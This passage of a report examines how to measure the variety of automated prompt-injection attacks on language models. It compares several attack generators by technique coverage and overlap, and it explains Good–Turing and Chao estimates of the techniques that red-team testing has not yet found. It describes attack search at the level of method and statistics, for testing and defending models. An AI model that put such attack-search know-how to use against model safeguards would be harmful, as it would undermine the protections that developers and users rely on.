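An attacker with more successes has more chances to include a rare technique. To allow for this, Damianakis and Psounis drew random sets of 98 successes from each attacker and averaged the number of techniques in each set. AutoPI's full search averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4, AutoDojo 18.9 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5.

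The result depends on the size of the sets. With sets of eight successes, PIMiner was ahead by 14.3 techniques to 10.1, but AutoPI overtook it at around 60. PIMiner had shown most of its 22 techniques by 98 successes, whereas AutoPI went on to reach 31. PIMiner leads in small sets because each of its attacks combines more techniques. On a second benchmark, its successful attacks contained 5.2 techniques on average, compared with 1.6 for AutoPI's. A curve of techniques found against number of successes would be more informative than a comparison at any single size.

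The researchers also measured how much successful attacks differ using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the share of two attacks' combined techniques that appear in both. FAR.AI used a similar overlap to discount near-duplicates. The mean distance between two successes was 0.75 for AutoPI, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. The measure tends to give higher distances to attacks with few techniques, because two attacks with one technique each are at distance 1 unless the technique is the same.

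All of these measures are circular, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to score them. The researchers added a check that uses no taxonomy. They masked the attacker's goal in each text, converted the text into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and measured how far apart the embeddings were. AutoPI and PIMiner were nearly level with one embedding model, at 0.47 and 0.45, but PIMiner was ahead with another, at 0.53 to AutoPI's roughly 0.5.

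AutoPI led with both models once the researchers excluded the 98 scenarios that the benchmark's own attack breaks. Excluding them is reasonable because AutoPI tries that attack first, which gives it 98 near-identical successes. But the evidence for AutoPI's greater variety is less clear than the count of 31 techniques against 22 makes it look.

### What stopping at the first success hides

AutoPI moves on to the next scenario as soon as one attack works. This saves money, but if ten techniques could all break a scenario, only those in the first successful attack count. The results therefore depend on the order of the search. AutoPI leaves most types of obfuscation until near the end, so it may never have tried them in scenarios where they would have worked. In the full search, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques had no success, and some of these might have succeeded if AutoPI had tried them earlier.

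Stopping early can make a weak model look better than a strong one. AutoPI begins with the benchmark's own attack, which contains five of the 34 techniques. If that attack worked in every scenario, AutoPI would never try anything else and would report 15% coverage for a model with almost no defences.

The remedy is to keep attacking each scenario until the budget runs out. AutoPI's full search made about 305,000 attempts in 946 scenarios, or 323 per scenario out of a possible 529. Using the whole budget everywhere would have taken at most 64% more attempts. A team that couldn't run that many attempts could use the whole budget on a random sample of scenarios.

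### Why a well-defended model gives low success coverage

Claude Haiku 5.5 was much more resistant, and AutoPI broke only 6 of 97 scenarios against it. AutoPI worked through the taxonomy in the other 91, so it tried essentially every technique, but its success coverage was 9 of 34, or 26%.

So few successes also make comparisons between attackers unreliable. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's coverage of the six broad classes on Haiku 5.5 was 25% to 400% higher than that of the other attackers. AutoPI covered five classes, Climbing the Hill four, PIMiner two and AutoDojo one, but each attacker had only four to six successes. A single extra success could have changed these percentages considerably.

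### Whether narrow attacks weaken defences

Variety matters partly because developers reuse successful attacks to train their models. If those attacks rely on a few techniques, the model may learn to resist only those. Damianakis and Psounis cite as evidence *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), in which He, Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on standard injection attacks and on attacks from an automated attacker that had mostly settled on two templates. After training, the success rate of one attack family absent from the training data rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

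Across all the fixed attacks absent from the training data, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and an adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Narrow training therefore helped overall but made the model more vulnerable to one kind of attack. The experiment had no comparison group trained on the same number of more varied attacks, so it can't show that narrowness caused that added vulnerability.

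He and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in a second experiment. They ran an automated attacker with and without a reward for using new strategies, and divided each run into five phases. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each phase's attacks and tested it on an unfamiliar attack family. Without the reward, the attack success rate rose from 20% for the copy trained on the first phase to 25% for the copy trained on the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%.

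These results only weakly support training on varied attacks. The final difference was five percentage points on one small model, and most of the improvement in the run with the reward came from its much worse start. Varied attacks plausibly make better training data, but AutoPI has not yet tested this by training a model on its own attacks.

### Estimating the chance of a new technique

Success coverage doesn't account for techniques missing from the list. The probability that the next successful attack will use a technique that hasn't succeeded before is called the missing mass, and statisticians can estimate it from how often each known technique has succeeded. The 18% novelty rate in published attacks does not measure this probability.

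Suppose that each success uses one technique, that successes are independent, and that a success uses technique i with probability pᵢ. After n successes, technique i is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected missing mass is therefore

E[Mₙ] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Let f₁ be the number of techniques that have appeared exactly once. For technique i to be one of them, it must account for one of the n successes and none of the others, so

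E[f₁] = Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 successes. *Forking* (2026) uses this identity to study how often language models meet unfamiliar text. Since one more success usually changes the missing mass very little, f₁/n is a good estimate of its current value. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War.

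Intuitively, if we set aside one success at random, its technique will be missing from the rest only if that technique occurred just once. This is true of f₁ of the n successes.

Suppose a red team has labelled 200 successes and found 40 techniques, of which 12 appeared once and 6 appeared twice. The estimated missing mass is 12/200 = 6%, so the team can expect a new technique about once in every 17 further successes. This rate is per success, so if only 5% of attempts succeed, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new technique is about 0.3%.

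A formula in Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives the typical error. With f₂ for the number of techniques seen twice, the mean squared error is approximately

[2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)] / n.

In the example, this is 0.00058. Its square root is 2.4 percentage points, so a rough 95% range for the missing mass is 1% to 11%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a stricter guarantee that holds whatever the techniques' probabilities are. With 200 successes, at 95% confidence, the estimate could be off by up to 36 points in either direction. Reducing that to five points would take more than 10,000 successes.

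### A lower bound on the number of techniques

A red team may also want to know how many techniques it hasn't found. The usual estimate is a lower bound on this number, f₀, calculated from how many techniques were seen once and how many were seen twice. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a paper on gaps in the data used to test machine learning systems, credits the estimate to the statistician Anne Chao.

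To derive it, write wᵢ for (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ and xᵢ for pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). The expected numbers of techniques seen zero times, once and twice are then

- E[f₀] = Σ wᵢ
- E[f₁] = n Σ wᵢxᵢ
- E[f₂] = ½n(n − 1) Σ wᵢxᵢ².

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result in algebra, states that (Σ wᵢxᵢ)² can't exceed (Σ wᵢ)(Σ wᵢxᵢ²). Substituting the three expected numbers and rearranging gives

E[f₀] ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × E[f₁]² / (2E[f₂]).

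In the example, the right-hand side is (199/200) × 12²/(2 × 6), or about 12. Adding the 40 known techniques puts the total at about 52 or more, so the team has found at most about 77% of them. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if every technique is equally likely. Otherwise the true number is higher, and there could be hundreds of very rare techniques that the team could not detect from 200 successes.

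The two results are compatible because unseen techniques are mostly rare. If 12 or more of them share 6% of future successes, each accounts for 0.5% or less on average. That might satisfy a team worried about everyday misuse, but it might not satisfy one worried about a single determined attacker, since a rare technique can still do serious damage.

The bound is an estimate, and small differences in the data can change it a lot. Six techniques appeared twice. If only three had, the estimated minimum would have been 64, and if nine had, it would have been 48.

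### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists use these estimates to work out how many species a survey missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. Each input is like an animal caught in the survey, and the path it takes through the code is like the animal's species.

In one example, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs through an image-processing library in 12 hours and found 4,944 paths. Of those paths, 447 appeared only once and 70 appeared twice. The Good–Turing estimate was about one new path per 142,000 inputs, and after 24 hours it had fallen to one per 1.3 million. If no input has crashed the program, this figure is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input will crash it, because a crash would count as a new species.

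The same method can predict what further testing would find. With f̂₀ for the estimated number of unseen techniques, the expected number of new ones in m more successes is

f̂₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(n f̂₀ + f₁))ᵐ].

In the red-team example, another 200 successes should reveal seven or eight new techniques. Böhme cites ecologists' advice not to extrapolate beyond twice the original sample size.

Longer extrapolations can produce impossible estimates. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of Good–Turing to estimate how many mathematical theorems language models know, extrapolating to 100 times the sample size. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, they estimated 515 theorems but only 478 mathematical concepts of all kinds, even though the concepts include the theorems.

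### Applications to AI testing

No published work appears to apply these estimates to jailbreak red teaming. The closest paper is *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), which deals with ordinary failures by coding agents. It estimates the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure, so that a developer can decide when to stop testing.

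A developer who checks the Good–Turing estimate after every session and stops when it is low enough will tend to stop when chance has made it too low. To avoid this, the researchers calculate an upper limit that, with 95% probability, holds at every point in the test, however often the developer checks. They tested the method by drawing sessions at random from about 5,000 real ones, in which failures fell into 538 categories.

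It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% per session. This is a modest assurance because at most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure, so a 10% chance of a new kind would mean that around half of all failures were new. A version that relied mostly on an automated judge needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions.

The method could in principle work for jailbreaks, treating each attempt as a session and each successful technique as a kind of failure. But it requires test sessions to resemble real use, or to differ from it in a way the developer can calculate, and red teams rarely know how often real attackers use each technique.

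### Attackers who copy and adapt

All of these estimates assume that successes are independent and that the probability of each technique stays the same. Attackers violate both assumptions. Suppose someone reads about the 12 techniques that succeeded once and repeats each one successfully. The total rises to 212 successes, and no technique has been seen only once, so the estimated missing mass falls from 6% to zero even though nobody has tried a new technique.

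A contest that rewards originality raises the estimate instead. Contestants abandon each technique once it has worked, so many techniques appear only once. The resulting estimate may be accurate for that contest but too high for criminals, who have good reason to repeat what works.

Automated attackers change their behaviour too. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reached new paths and use them to generate more. Böhme found that the estimates still became more accurate as testing continued, because the fuzzer's behaviour stabilised. But early estimates could be far off. Based on the 12-hour figures for the image library, the estimated total is about 6,370 paths, but after a week the estimate was 5,408. The earlier estimate was supposed to be a lower bound, yet it was 18% higher than the later one, a gap several times larger than random error would normally explain.

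AutoPI is further from random sampling than a fuzzer is, because it goes through its taxonomy in a fixed order and stops when something works. Applying Good–Turing to its successes would mostly measure the effects of that procedure. FAR.AI's random sample of 1,000 combinations comes much closer to meeting Good–Turing's assumptions, but it draws on a fixed list of 67 primitives. Böhme stresses that the estimates cover only what the tester can generate, so they could not reveal primitives missing from that list.

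Counting people instead of prompts would partly correct for copying. Each independent attacker would be one observation, so a technique that worked for only one person would count as seen once, no matter how many times that person succeeded with it.

When an observation can contain several techniques, f₁/n estimates the average number of new techniques in the next observation. The chance of seeing at least one new technique can be lower than this average, because one observation may contain several new techniques.

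### Labels that split or merge techniques

The estimates depend almost entirely on the rarest techniques, so they are very sensitive to labelling. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that treating paraphrases as separate types inflates the number of types seen only once, and therefore the estimated missing mass.

In the red-team example, suppose a stricter labeller splits three of the techniques seen twice into two different techniques each. More than nine in ten successes keep their labels, but there are now 43 techniques, with 18 seen once and three seen twice. The estimated missing mass rises from 6% to 9%, and the minimum number of techniques rises from 52 to 97. Merging has the opposite effect. If the labeller decides that six of the techniques seen once are variations of common ones, the missing mass falls to 3% and the minimum to 37.

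Even a few plain labeling mistakes can also matter, because a wrong label can easily create a technique that appears only once. If 3% of the 200 labels were wrong, those six errors could account for half of the 12 techniques seen once. A second person should therefore check every technique that appears once or twice, which in the example means checking only 24 successes.

A fixed list of labels can also hide new techniques. If the labeller must choose from 34 techniques, they will put an unfamiliar attack in the nearest category, and it will eventually look as if nothing is left to find. A "none of these" option would prevent this.

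### New models and new techniques

The probabilities in these formulas depend on both the attackers and the model, so updating the model can change the estimate sharply even if the attackers stay the same. Suppose the developer blocks the most common techniques, which produced 160 of the 200 successes, and the rest still work. The remaining 40 successes include all 12 techniques seen once, so the estimated missing mass rises from 12/200, or 6%, to 12/40, or 30%. It rises because the unseen techniques now make up a larger share of what still works, not because there are more of them.

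Attackers also develop new techniques. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *RedDarwin* that an automated search started with a list of 47 attack methods and produced working techniques that were not on it. An estimate based on earlier successes can't account for techniques that attackers could not yet produce.
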